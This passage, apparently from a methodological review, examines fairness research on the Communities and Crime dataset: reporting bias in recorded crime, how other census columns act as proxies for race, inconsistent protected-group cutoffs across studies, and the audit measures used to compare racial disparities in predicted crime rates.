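Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. Their simulation therefore isolates the effect of patrols and cannot measure bias already in the records. They also assumed that a single officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, which is probably much too high for most offences.

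Communities and Crime contains only one year of crime counts, so fitting a model to it once does not create a feedback loop in which the model's predictions affect its later training data. The counts may still reflect where police chose to patrol before 1995.

### Is serious violence recorded more evenly?

Some researchers argue that feedback is mainly a problem for drug crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, selected patrol areas by predicting murders, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults. It used these offences on the grounds that reports of them depend less on police being nearby, whereas officers have more discretion over drug arrests. The same four offences make up the violent crime rate in Communities and Crime, so the Oakland results don't directly apply to it.

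The dataset partly supports this argument. Murders are hard to hide and account for only 1% of the violent crime rate, yet the murder rate has a correlation of 0.67 with it. We would expect a much weaker correlation if recorded violence mainly reflected reporting habits and patrols. Much of the variation between communities is therefore probably real.

Underreporting by victims can distort recorded crime rates regardless of police presence. Semsar and colleagues summarise a study of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes, then removed some according to each district's victimisation and reporting rates. Two prediction models both identified too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. The simulation didn't include patrols, so feedback between patrols and recorded crime could not have caused the error. About three in ten aggravated assaults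 in the US go unreported, so the same error could occur with serious violence.

### Accurate predictions of a wrong rate

Suppose two groups of towns both suffer 1,000 violent crimes per 100,000 people. In one group, people report 70% of the crimes and the police record 90% of those reports, which gives a recorded rate of 630. In the other, people report 55% and the police record 80%, which gives 440. A model that predicts these recorded rates exactly has no error in either group when measured against the records. It also satisfies separation, the condition that predictions don't depend on the protected attribute among communities with the same recorded crime rate. Yet it understates crime by 370 in the first group and 560 in the second. A government that used it to fund services for victims would give too little to the towns where victims are least likely to report crimes.

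Errors and gaps in the recorded crime rate affect a sizeable body of research. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that 26 of the 558 fairness articles they surveyed used Communities and Crime, making it the fourth most popular dataset. An audit that compares predictions only with the dataset's recorded rates cannot detect errors in those rates.

Researchers can look for suspicious records without knowing the true amount of crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flags large differences. A flag gives investigators a reason to examine an area's records, but it doesn't show how many crimes are missing or why.

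## How other columns reveal race after the racial columns are removed

The simplest attempt to keep race out of a crime model is to delete the racial columns before fitting it, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as ineffective because the remaining columns still contain much of the same information. Poverty, family structure and housing all vary with a community's racial make-up. When the Black share is removed, a regression puts more weight on columns like these, so its predictions can stay closely tied to race.

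### What the remaining columns absorb

The earlier example of overlapping predictors gave the Black share a standardised coefficient of 0.49 and poverty one of 0.27, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two columns. If an analyst deletes the Black share and fits the model again, the coefficient of poverty becomes

0.27 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.52

Poverty absorbs half of the deleted coefficient because a community one standard deviation above the mean in poverty is, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean in its Black share. The same thing happens in a linear regression with any number of columns:

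new weight of column j = old weight of column j + (weight of the deleted column) × dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the weight of column j in a separate regression that predicts the deleted column from the remaining columns. Econometricians call the added term omitted-variable bias. Because of it, the refitted model makes the same predictions as the original would if it used the best linear estimate of each community's Black share from the other columns instead of the actual share.

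The effect of deleting the racial column therefore depends on how well the remaining columns estimate it. In the example's full model, a community one standard deviation higher in its Black share has a predicted crime rate 0.63 standard deviations higher, of which 0.49 comes directly from the Black share and 0.14 comes through poverty. After deletion, the total difference falls to 0.26. If the remaining columns explain a fraction R² of the variance in the deleted column, deletion removes only 1 − R² of its direct contribution. Poverty alone explains 25% of the variance in the Black share, so deletion removes three quarters of the direct contribution. If the remaining columns together explained 90%, deletion would remove a tenth.

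*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) splits the disparity between groups' average predictions into a direct part, an indirect part that runs through other columns, and an interaction between the two. A further term covers differences in how widely predictions vary within each group. Suppose the Black share in the example takes only two values, high and low, with the same correlations as before. The direct part is 0.49² = 0.24, the indirect part is (0.27 × 0.5)² = 0.02, and the interaction is 2 × 0.49 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.13. Deleting the Black share sets the direct part and the interaction to zero, but the indirect part, which runs through poverty, more than triples to (0.52 × 0.5)² = 0.07. The disparity between average predictions therefore falls from 0.39 to 0.07.

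Many columns in the Communities and Crime dataset can, like poverty, reveal a community's racial composition. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) sorts the communities into fifths by the Black share of their population and plots three other columns for each fifth: children living with two parents, residents below the poverty level, and occupied housing. All three differ clearly from one fifth to the next.

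### A definition of a proxy inside a model

A column can be closely associated with race and still do no harm if the model doesn't use it. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore counts something as a proxy only if it is associated with the protected attribute and influences the model's output. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) adapted this definition from classification models to linear regression and tested it on the Communities and Crime dataset.

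They start from the terms of the model, each of which is a column multiplied by its weight. A component is a partial sum of these terms:

P = α₁ × w₁ × (column 1) + α₂ × w₂ × (column 2) + …

where every α lies between 0 and 1. An α of 0 leaves a term out, 1 includes all of it, and 0.7 includes 70% of it. Fractions matter because 70% of one term plus all of another can be a stronger proxy than any combination of whole terms. The limits on α also keep the search honest. A component can only contain what the model really uses, so a column with a weight of zero can't contribute, however well it predicts race.

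Yeom and colleagues then define two measures:

- **Association** is the squared correlation between the component and the protected attribute, and runs from 0 to 1.
- **Influence** is the variance of the component divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

Variance is used because it measures how much the predictions depend on the component. Suppose someone replaces a community's value of P with that of another community chosen at random and leaves the rest of the prediction unchanged. The average squared change in the prediction is twice the variance of P.

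A component is a proxy if its association reaches a threshold ε and its influence reaches a threshold δ. The whole model is also a component, with every α equal to 1 and an influence of 1. If its predictions have any linear association with race, the whole model therefore counts as a proxy when ε is low enough.

### How the search works

A model with 90 columns has infinitely many components, so nobody can check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues search them geometrically. They represent race and each term in the model as arrows. The length of a term's arrow is its standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. A component is the sum of some shortened term arrows, and it has a high association with race if it points in nearly the same direction as race's arrow or nearly the opposite one. For a threshold of 0.85, the component must lie within about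 23 degrees of the line through race's arrow. These directions form two cones, and the task is to find the longest component inside either of them.

Second-order cone programming is a fast, reliable method for problems with cone-shaped limits, but it can only maximise a weighted sum, and the length of a component isn't one. The exact version of the search maximises the length anyway, so the software may stop short of the true maximum. If it does find the maximum, the result is conclusive, because the model contains a proxy if and only if the longest permitted component reaches the influence threshold.

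The approximate version replaces the length of the component with the total length of its shortened arrows. That total is a weighted sum, so the standard method works. It is never smaller than the true length, because arrows pointing in different directions partly cancel when added. If the total falls below the threshold, the model has no proxy at the chosen settings. If it reaches the threshold, the model may or may not have one.

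### Proxies in the Communities and Crime dataset

Yeom and colleagues removed the columns that measure race directly and those with missing data, which left 90 inputs. That number is consistent with removing 22 mostly blank police columns, the four columns for racial shares and the six for income by race. They fitted a linear regression to predict the violent crime rate and measured race as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents.

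This racial difference has an association of 0.48 with recorded violent crime and 0.65 with the model's predictions. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias in the data, but the increase partly reflects how regression works. Predictions omit the variation that the columns cannot explain, which raises the correlation. Suppose the model explains two thirds of the variance in crime. A community one standard deviation higher on the racial difference would then have, on average, a recorded rate 0.69 standard deviations higher and a predicted rate 0.66 higher, both measured on the scale of recorded crime. The predictions would therefore correlate more strongly with the racial difference without widening the gap in crime rates.

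The search found a proxy made from 58 of the 90 inputs, with an influence of 0.34 at an association threshold of 0.85. The best single column had an association of 0.73. A combination of columns can be more strongly associated with race than any one of them because each column reflects race imperfectly, and the imperfections partly cancel. For example, if two columns each have an association of 0.49 with race and are otherwise unrelated, their sum has an association of 0.66.

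The 58-column proxy also shows that deleting racial columns can achieve little here, because a linear combination of the remaining columns captures at least 85% of the variance in the racial difference. If that difference had been a column in the model, deleting it would have removed at most 15% of its direct contribution to the racial gap in predictions. An analyst who reviewed the columns one at a time would have underestimated how much they reveal about race together.

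Another proxy had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, which looks impossible for a part of a whole. The explanation is that large terms can cancel. Suppose a model has just two columns, with a correlation of 0.97 and standardised weights of 4 and −4. Each term has a variance of 16, but the variance of the predictions is

16 + 16 − 2 × 0.97 × 16 = 0.96

Each term then has an influence of about 17, although the predictions hardly vary. Opposing weights like these are common when several columns measure nearly the same thing, such as income per head and family income. The influence measure is based on changing one term while holding the other fixed, which gives combinations that few real towns have. An influence of 14.5 is therefore mostly a sign of overlapping columns, and the 58-column proxy is better evidence that race affects the predictions.

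*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) deletes more columns than Yeom and colleagues did. It removes the racial shares, four age shares, the foreign-born share and the share with limited English, along with columns broken down by race or immigration. This leaves 72 predictors, and the study still trains its models under an explicit fairness constraint. Other remedies can also leave disparities in place. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), Bo, Hu and colleagues predicted crime rates for electoral wards in Bristol, England. Their models generally made larger errors in wards with few white residents, and four common methods of adjusting the training data or its weights often failed to narrow such gaps.

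### Weaker proxies in Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Yeom and colleagues ran the same search on the Strategic Subject List, a model that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The model has eight inputs, including age, previous arrests for violent offences and gang membership. Without access to the model, they fitted a regression to its published scores for 290,085 Black and white people. The regression explained about 80% of the variance in the scores, so the results apply to a close approximation of the model.

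| Association threshold | Influence found by exact search | Upper limit from approximate search | True influence of the component it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 | 0.0270 | 0.0080 |

At an association threshold of 0.05, neither search found a component that accounted for even 1% of the variance in the scores. In the Communities and Crime model, a component with an association 17 times as high accounted for a third of the variance. The table also shows that the approximate search overestimated influence by a factor of two to almost four. The exact search stopped early at the last two thresholds, and at 0.05 it missed a stronger component that the approximate search found.

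Part of the contrast may arise because the Chicago data describe people, and averages for whole towns are often more closely correlated than the traits of individuals. The small number of inputs also gives a model fewer ways to reconstruct race. A weak association with race doesn't show that the Chicago scores were accurate or that police used them fairly.

In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the study, one reviewer raised two further doubts. The reviewer pointed out that nobody knows the right answer for real datasets like these, so the experiments can't show how often the method is wrong, and also asked how to choose the association threshold. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already means a correlation of about 0.22. The Communities and Crime model fails that standard by a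 wide margin.

### Exempting a justified predictor

Some columns may belong in a model despite their association with race. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst name one such column as exempt. A proxy is then acceptable if it stops being a proxy when the exempt column is removed, and if its association with race is not much higher than that of the exempt column alone. The second condition is needed because a column unrelated to race could combine with the exempt one to reproduce race exactly, and the first condition alone would allow that combination.

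In the Chicago analysis, gang membership, the input most associated with race, was exempted as a plausible cause of involvement in violence. Every remaining component then had an association with race below 0.033. Most of the proxy use in the scores thus came from one column, so a critic could focus on whether using that column is justified.

In Communities and Crime, exempting any one column made little difference, because so many columns overlap that the others still form a proxy nearly as strong. Yeom and colleagues left exempting several columns at once to future work. They added that a "cursory analysis" suggested the columns in these proxies were not justifiable correlates of race, but such an analysis is weak support for so broad a judgement. Peterson and Krivo found that disadvantage accounts for much of the difference in violence between Black and white neighbourhoods, so there is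 a reasonable case for exempting at least poverty and joblessness. If an analyst exempted every column with a similar case, the search might find little left to flag.

Lenders face the same choice, and no statistic can settle it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, notes that credit scores clearly differ between demographic groups, yet reviewers accept them as inputs. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes a similar point about zip codes, which one person can exclude as a proxy for race and another can insist contain legitimate information.

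### Why association alone is not enough

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes an early observation by legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst that criteria "genuinely relevant" to a decision are sometimes also reliable proxies for group membership. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, illustrates this with a genetic test for sickle cell disease. The test result is associated with race because the gene variant is. But the test predicts the disease because of the gene, so it would be odd to say that it uses race.

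Tschantz compares different authors' definitions and finds that they combine a handful of elements. The table applies four of them to the poverty column in the two-predictor example.

| Element | Question | Answer for poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Does poverty predict the Black share? | Partly: it explains 25% of the variance |
| Use | Does a change in the poverty figure change the prediction? | Yes: its coefficient is 0.52 |
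| Substitution | Does the model rely more on poverty when the Black share is missing? | Yes: the coefficient rises from 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Capacity-induced use | Is poverty useful because it predicts the Black share? | Perhaps in part: 0.27 remains with the Black share in the model |

For Yeom and colleagues, a proxy requires both capacity and use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a stricter view from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who hold that a proxy must get its predictive power from its association with the protected characteristic. Under that view, the sickle cell test would not be a proxy. Tschantz doubts that any definition can meet all the expectations placed on it, because a precise one will either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. The second risk is real for census columns, since nearly all of them are related to race.

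### Comparing models with and without race

Insurance regulators have developed a practical test for substitution. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a draft Colorado rule under which an insurer would fit one model with race and one without, then look for coefficients that shift. The Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores. In the example above, the test would flag poverty because its coefficient nearly doubles when the Black share is removed.

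Huang and Hooker found a serious error in how analysts judge whether a shift is larger than chance would produce. The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, so it exaggerates the uncertainty and hides real shifts. They applied the usual formula and a corrected one to zip-code data on 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers. With the corrected formula, all 34 had statistically significant shifts, and 16 of those also exceeded the threshold for concern.

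A significant shift doesn't show why a column stands in for race. In the earlier invented case, crime depended only on long-term disadvantage and race had no effect of its own, yet the coefficients were the same 0.49 and 0.27. Under this test, poverty would count as a proxy for the Black share, even though both columns were imperfect measures of long-term disadvantage. Tschantz adds that the result can depend on the fitting method. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, divides the weight equally between two identical columns. Each column's coefficient then doubles when the other is removed, so an auditor could call either one a proxy for the other.

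### Causal definitions

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, argue that answering the question requires assumptions about what causes what. They draw these assumptions as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and offer two ways to use it to judge discrimination.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical approach, which treats every path from race to the prediction as discriminatory unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, one whose dependence on race the analyst accepts. They illustrate the idea with sex and college admissions at Berkeley. Women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments, and someone who accepts the choice of department would call it a resolving variable. In a crime model, someone might treat poverty the same way. The other approach, which they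 call benevolent, permits every path except those through variables the analyst has named as proxies. The prediction must then stay the same when someone intervenes to change the proxy.

Deleting a named proxy doesn't always stop a model's predictions from depending on it. Suppose the proxy is housing segregation, each unit of segregation raises poverty by 0.5 units, and the model gives poverty a weight of 0.4. Without a segregation column, a one-unit rise in segregation still raises the prediction by 0.2. Keeping the column with a weight of −0.2 would cancel that effect exactly.

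These definitions deal with the sickle cell objection, but their assumptions are hard to check. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that observed data alone can't in general determine whether a model has unresolved discrimination, because different causal diagrams can generate identical data. The diagrams also contain no loops, which makes them hard to apply to community crime data, where crime and racial composition influence each other over time. Yeom and colleagues' definition doesn't need such assumptions because it treats every association with race as suspect, but it therefore flags columns that may be legitimate.

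### Proxies that a correlation misses

Squared correlation suits a linear model, which can use only straight-line relationships. A decision tree can also exploit a single range or value of a column. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes a test for this. It divides a column into ranges, finds the one with the highest proportion of members of the protected group, and flags the column if that proportion reaches

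T = B × π ÷ (1 − π + B × π)

where π is the group's share of all records and B is the strength of evidence required. With π = 0.2 and B = 19, the threshold is 83%. Tying it to π means that a column needs equally strong evidence to count as a proxy for a small group or a large one.

In a simulation, Sharma concentrated group members in one part of a column's range. At the strongest setting, they made up 91% of the records there, but the column's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. An association threshold of 0.05 would not have flagged the column.

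The columns for income by race in Communities and Crime could contain a proxy of this type, because a Black income of zero can indicate that a community has very few Black residents. An analyst who deletes the racial shares but keeps these incomes leaves that information in the data. If at least 83% of the communities with a Black income of zero were in the fifth of communities with the lowest Black shares, the test would flag the column at B = 19.

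Sharma's test examines one column at a time, so it would miss much of the power that 58 columns have together as a proxy for race. It also requires each record to be either in a group or not, or to have an estimated probability of membership. A community with a 30% Black population meets neither requirement until someone chooses a cutoff.

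## How studies turn racial shares and incomes into a protected group

Researchers designed most fairness measures for data about people, where each record belongs to one racial group. Each row in Communities and Crime describes a town instead. Fabris and colleagues list race and geography as the dataset's sensitive features, but the file records race only as shares of each town's population. A study that compares two groups therefore needs a rule for which towns belong to the protected group. These rules differ so much that the same town can be in the group in one study and outside it in another.

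### What 0.06 and 0.5 mean in percentages

Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) report in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* that researchers typically split the Communities and Crime dataset at a normalised Black share of 0.06. This gives 1,038 "Black" and 956 "non-Black" communities.

On the normalised scale, 1.00 means a Black share of 52.1% or more (the mean of 9.34% plus three standard deviations of 14.25 points each). A value of 0.06 therefore means about 3.1%, and 0.5 means about 26%. Because the file rounds to two decimal places, every share between roughly 2.9% and 3.4% appears as 0.06.

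The median community is 2.9% Black, so a cut at 0.06 divides the dataset almost in half. Both groups are then large enough to give stable averages, but "Black" is a misleading label for the group above the cut. Le Quy and colleagues describe that group as "dominated by" Black people, although the mean for the whole dataset implies that its average Black share is only 15–18%. They also found that it contains 115 of the 122 communities with the most violent crime (a normalised rate above 0.7, or about 1,700 per 100,000 residents). This means that nearly all of these high-crime communities were at least 3% Black, not that nearly all were mostly Black.

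Researchers still use near-even splits. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) divided the communities by Black share into groups of 1,032 and 962. They don't state the cutoff, but given these sizes it was probably close to the median.

### Studies that use a cut of "50%"

Other studies define the protected group as communities that are more than half Black. This cutoff is easy to get wrong in the normalised file, where a Black share of 50% corresponds to a value of 0.96, not 0.5.

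*Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) describes its cutoff as a Black share above 50% and reports 219 protected communities and 1,775 others. These counts are hard to reconcile with a cutoff of 50% if that figure is an actual percentage. Given the published mean and standard deviation, 219 communities that were more than half Black could have an average Black share of at most about 52%, and only if all the other communities had identical Black shares. It's not credible that nearly all of the 219 were just above 50%, since the dataset includes a community that is 97% Black. A group of 219 would be unremarkable with a cutoff of 26%.

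Du and colleagues also set aside part of their training data according to whether the "ratio" of people in poverty was below 0.05, and 70% of the communities were below it. This cutoff can't be a 5% poverty rate, because the median community has a rate of 9.3%. It would make sense on the normalised column that counts poor people, where 0.05 is about 6,400 people.

The evidence for other studies varies:

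- *Discriminatory Transfer* (2017) uses a Black share "above 50%", but it also separates communities with populations above and below 0.05. Only normalised populations can be that small, so its 50% is almost certainly 26%.
- Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, and *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) also put the cut at 50%. Both describe data with 128 columns, which matches the normalised file (the other version has 147), so they probably made the same substitution.
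- Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity*, probably used real percentages. They removed rows without a crime rate and rescaled the crime rates themselves, and neither step is necessary with the normalised file.

A mistaken cutoff for the protected group changes which communities the results describe, though it doesn't invalidate the mathematics of the fairness method. A finding about "majority-Black communities" may concern towns where only a quarter of the residents are Black.

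### Rules that use several racial groups

Heidari and colleagues treat a community as protected if its Black, Hispanic and Asian shares add up to more than 50%, and they describe such a community as majority non-white. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, ask whether the majority of residents are white. The two rules can disagree because Hispanic residents may be of any race. A town that is 60% Hispanic could be 70% white if most of its Hispanic residents marked "white" on the census. Heidari and colleagues would protect it, while Ruf and Detyniecki would class it as majority white. A cutoff of 0.5 also doesn't identify a white majority in the normalised file, where a white share of 0.5 means about 67%.

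*Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) assigns each community a single race, with 79% labeled white, 11% Black, 6% Hispanic and 4% Asian. Its predictors include the police budget, and missing values greatly reduced its sample, so these percentages probably describe places with large police departments better than they describe typical small towns.

*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) labels each of the four racial shares "low" below 0.2 and "high" otherwise, which allows 16 combinations. The 0.2 cutoff must refer to the dataset's normalised values, unless the percentages were converted to fractions first, because the unnormalised version records 20% as 20. On the normalised scale, 0.2 corresponds to about 10% for the Black and Hispanic shares, 3% for the Asian share and 48% for the white share.

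Some analyses use racial shares as a continuous measure instead of dividing communities into groups. Yeom and colleagues measured race as the Black share minus the white share when searching for proxies. Du and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the Black share as the continuous measure.

### A rule that names the income columns

In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) tested penalties for unequal predictions on six datasets, including Communities and Crime. They worried that police might assign officers using a model that predicted much better for violent white communities than for violent non-white ones. According to their appendix, they split the communities into two groups by whether the percentage of Black residents exceeded the percentages of white, Native American, Asian and Hispanic residents. But the columns they name in brackets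 are blackPerCap, whitePerCap, indianPerCap, AsianPerCap and HispPerCap, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository defines as per-capita incomes.

As written, the rule would select communities where Black residents have a higher average income than each of the other four groups. The number of Black residents would matter little, though the rule would probably favour places with very few, where one high earner can set the average. A community with a recorded Black income of zero could never qualify, even if the zero only meant that the census sample had missed its Black residents.

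Normalisation would distort the comparison further, because the income columns have different scales. Black residents with an average income of $15,000 would appear better off than white residents with $16,568.

The error may be only in the text. Berk and colleagues could have used the right columns in their code and copied the wrong names into the appendix. They report 227 communities in the smaller group, which unfortunately fits more than one explanation:

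- **Actual percentages.** The rule would select communities where Black residents are the largest group. There are almost certainly fewer than 227 of these, for the same reason that 219 was too many for a true cut at 50%.
- **Normalised shares.** In a town with only Black and white residents, a Black share of about 29% would be enough to exceed the normalised white share. That is close to the 26% cut that gave 219 communities, so 227 is plausible.
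- **Incomes.** If each of the five groups were equally likely to have the highest income, Black income would come first in about 400 communities. Black incomes are below white, Asian and Native American incomes on average, so 227 is plausible here too.

Running the last two comparisons on the public file would show whether either gives exactly 227.

Two closely related studies did not repeat the rule. Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the original paper, used the combined non-white share a year later. Steinberg and colleagues applied the group penalty from Berk and colleagues to the same dataset but treated communities that were more than 50% Black as the protected group. Anyone who copies the column names from the appendix will group communities by income, whatever the original code did.

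Other popular datasets have similar problems. Fabris and colleagues point out that many studies use sex as the protected attribute in German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, although documentation shows the data don't reliably record sex. They attribute such errors partly to poor documentation and partly to researchers overlooking the documentation that exists.

### One town under every rule

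An invented town is 58% white, 30% Black, 4% Asian, and 8% Native American or another race. Hispanic residents, who may be of any race, make up 22%. Income per head is $17,000 for white residents, $16,000 for Asian residents, $12,000 for Black residents, $11,000 for Native American residents and $10,500 for Hispanic residents. A dash means that no group size is available for the comparison.

| Rule | Study | Communities in each group | The invented town |
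|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised Black share cut at 0.06 (3%) | Le Quy and colleagues | 1,038 and 956 | Protected |
| Black share, cut not stated | Le Nhat and colleagues | 1,032 and 962 | Probably in the group with higher Black shares |
| Normalised Black share above 0.5 (26%) | Du and colleagues, as the group sizes suggest | 219 and 1,775 | Protected |
| Actual Black share above 50% | Steinberg and colleagues, as described | – | Not protected |
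| Black, Hispanic and Asian shares total over 50% | Heidari and colleagues | – | Protected, at 56% |
| Majority white or not | Ruf and Detyniecki | – | Majority white |
| Black income above the other four | Berk and colleagues, as written | 227 and 1,767 | Smaller group: no |
| Normalised Black share above the other shares | Berk and colleagues, a possible reading | 227 and 1,767 | Smaller group: yes |
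| Each normalised share cut at 0.2 | *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* | 16 combinations | "High" for all four groups |
| Black share minus white share | Yeom and colleagues | No groups | −28 points |
| Continuous Black share | Du and colleagues | No groups | 30% |

The town's classification depends as much on the scale as on the rule. Most of its residents are white and well under half are Black, but its normalised shares are 0.36 white and 0.58 Black.

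### Fairness to places and fairness to people

Every two-group rule puts all residents of a community in the same group. With a cut at 50%, Black people who live in mostly white towns fall in the unprotected group. Lowering the cut to 3% puts nearly all Black residents in the protected group, but also many white residents. For example, a town that is 4% Black counts as protected even though 96% of its residents are not Black.

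The usual calculations also don't weight communities by population. In the larger version of the dataset, New York City has about 6% of all residents but is one row out of 2,215, so it has the same weight in a group average as the smallest town, which has 10,005 people.

A model can treat groups of places equally but groups of people unequally, as an invented example shows. Only Town P is more than half Black. The error is the predicted number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents minus the recorded number.

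| Community | Residents | Black residents | Other residents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town P (protected) | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| City Q | 500,000 | 150,000 | 350,000 | +200 |
| City R | 500,000 | 10,000 | 490,000 | −200 |

The average error is zero in the protected group and zero in the unprotected one, so an audit that compares these averages finds no disparity. To measure the result for people, we can weight each community's error by its number of Black residents:

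(6,000 × 0 + 150,000 × 200 − 10,000 × 200) ÷ 166,000 = +169

For the average Black resident, the model overestimates local violent crime by 169 per 100,000, while for the average resident of another race it underestimates it by 33. Nearly all of the difference comes from Black residents of City Q, whom the rule leaves out of the protected group.

Weighting by residents is an improvement, but it assumes that a prediction affects everyone in a community equally. If the police in City Q responded to a high forecast mainly by patrolling its Black neighbourhoods, the calculation would understate the burden on Black residents. The dataset has no neighbourhood-level information that could show this.

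An experiment by Heidari and colleagues illustrates the difficulty of applying ideas about individuals to places. Their theory of equal opportunity concerns which differences a person can fairly be held responsible for, but the experiment treats each neighbourhood as an individual. It assigns each one a level of wellbeing based on its recorded crime, its predicted crime and whether it is majority white. If a neighbourhood scores 0.8 for both recorded and predicted crime, on a scale where 1 means the least crime, its wellbeing is 0.92 if it is majority white and 3.72 if it isn't. Two otherwise identical neighbourhoods with non-white shares of 49% and 51% therefore get very different levels of wellbeing, and the higher figure applies even to white residents of the second. Heidari and colleagues say they made up the formulas for illustration, so the experiment demonstrates their method rather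 than measuring any effect on residents.

### Whether results from different studies are comparable

Comparisons within one study are still informative because every method is tested on the same groups, but comparing the size of a disparity across studies is much less safe. For example, the earlier regression on the Black share alone adds about 27 predicted violent crimes per 100,000 residents for each percentage point. If communities below the 0.06 cut average 1% Black and those above the 0.5 cut average 40%, the mean for the whole dataset determines the averages of the other two groups.

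| Normalised cut | Average Black share above the cut | Average Black share below the cut | Gap in average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17% | 1% | about 430 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 5.6% | about 930 |

The model and its predictions are identical in both rows, but the measured disparity more than doubles. If one study reported a gap of 930 and another reported 430 after applying a debiasing method, the method might not have reduced the disparity at all.

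Small protected groups add random error because a few unusual towns could noticeably change a group's result. Du and colleagues tested their models on 599 communities, of which about 66 would be protected if the test set had the same mix as the full data. Berk and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested on one at a time, so each part had about 23 communities from the smaller group.

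Two studies' results are comparable only if they use the same columns, data version, cutoff and measure of disparity. Reporting the cutoff in actual percentages, with the group sizes, would let readers check most of this. Using the Black share as a continuous variable removes the arbitrary cutoff, but New York City still counts as much as a town of 10,000 people unless the analyst accounts for population.

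## How audits measure racial disparities in predicted crime rates

Once a study has sorted communities into two groups, an audit can compare the groups' predicted crime rates, their prediction errors, or the predicted rates for communities in each group that have the same recorded rate. These comparisons often give different results. In the invented example below, B is the protected group, rates are violent crimes per 100,000 residents, and an error is the predicted rate minus the recorded rate.

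| Community | Recorded rate | Predicted rate | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 400 | 500 | +100 | 10,000 |
| A2 | 800 | 700 | −100 | 10,000 |
| B1 | 400 | 600 | +200 | 40,000 |
| B2 | 1,200 | 1,100 | −100 | 10,000 |

### Differences in predictions

The simplest measure is the difference in average prediction:

average prediction in B − average prediction in A = 850 − 600 = 250

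A model satisfies mean demographic parity when the difference between groups' average predicted crime rates is zero. This difference measures the burden on a group whose communities receive higher predictions, whatever the reason. It doesn't use recorded crime, so it can't distinguish a real difference in crime from model error.

Equal averages can still hide unequal treatment. If the model subtracted 250 from both predictions in group B, they would be 350 and 850, and both groups would average 600. But a police department that sent extra patrols wherever the prediction exceeded 800 would send them to half of group B and none of group A. Full distributional parity rules this out. It requires that, for every possible threshold, the same share of each group has a prediction at or above it. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, favour this condition partly because people often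 turn a score into a decision with a threshold of their own. An audit can report the largest violation:

largest value, over all thresholds, of |share of B at or above the threshold − share of A at or above it|

In the original example this is 50 percentage points. For instance, at a threshold of 600, both B communities qualify but only one A community does. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole dataset instead of the other group, which gives 25 points for the same predictions.

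*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* argues that full parity restricts the spread and extremes of predictions as well as their average, which can reduce accuracy for no benefit if the concern is only a systematic shift in averages.

### Differences in errors

The difference in average error shows whether a model systematically overstates crime in one group:

average error in B − average error in A = 50 − 0 = 50

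Overestimates and underestimates cancel in this calculation. Group A has an average error of zero although both of its predictions are wrong by 100. Heidari and colleagues therefore used two measures that keep the errors apart:

- **Positive residual difference:** |average positive error in B − average positive error in A| = |200 − 100| = 100
- **Negative residual difference:** |average negative error in B − average negative error in A| = |−100 − (−100)| = 0

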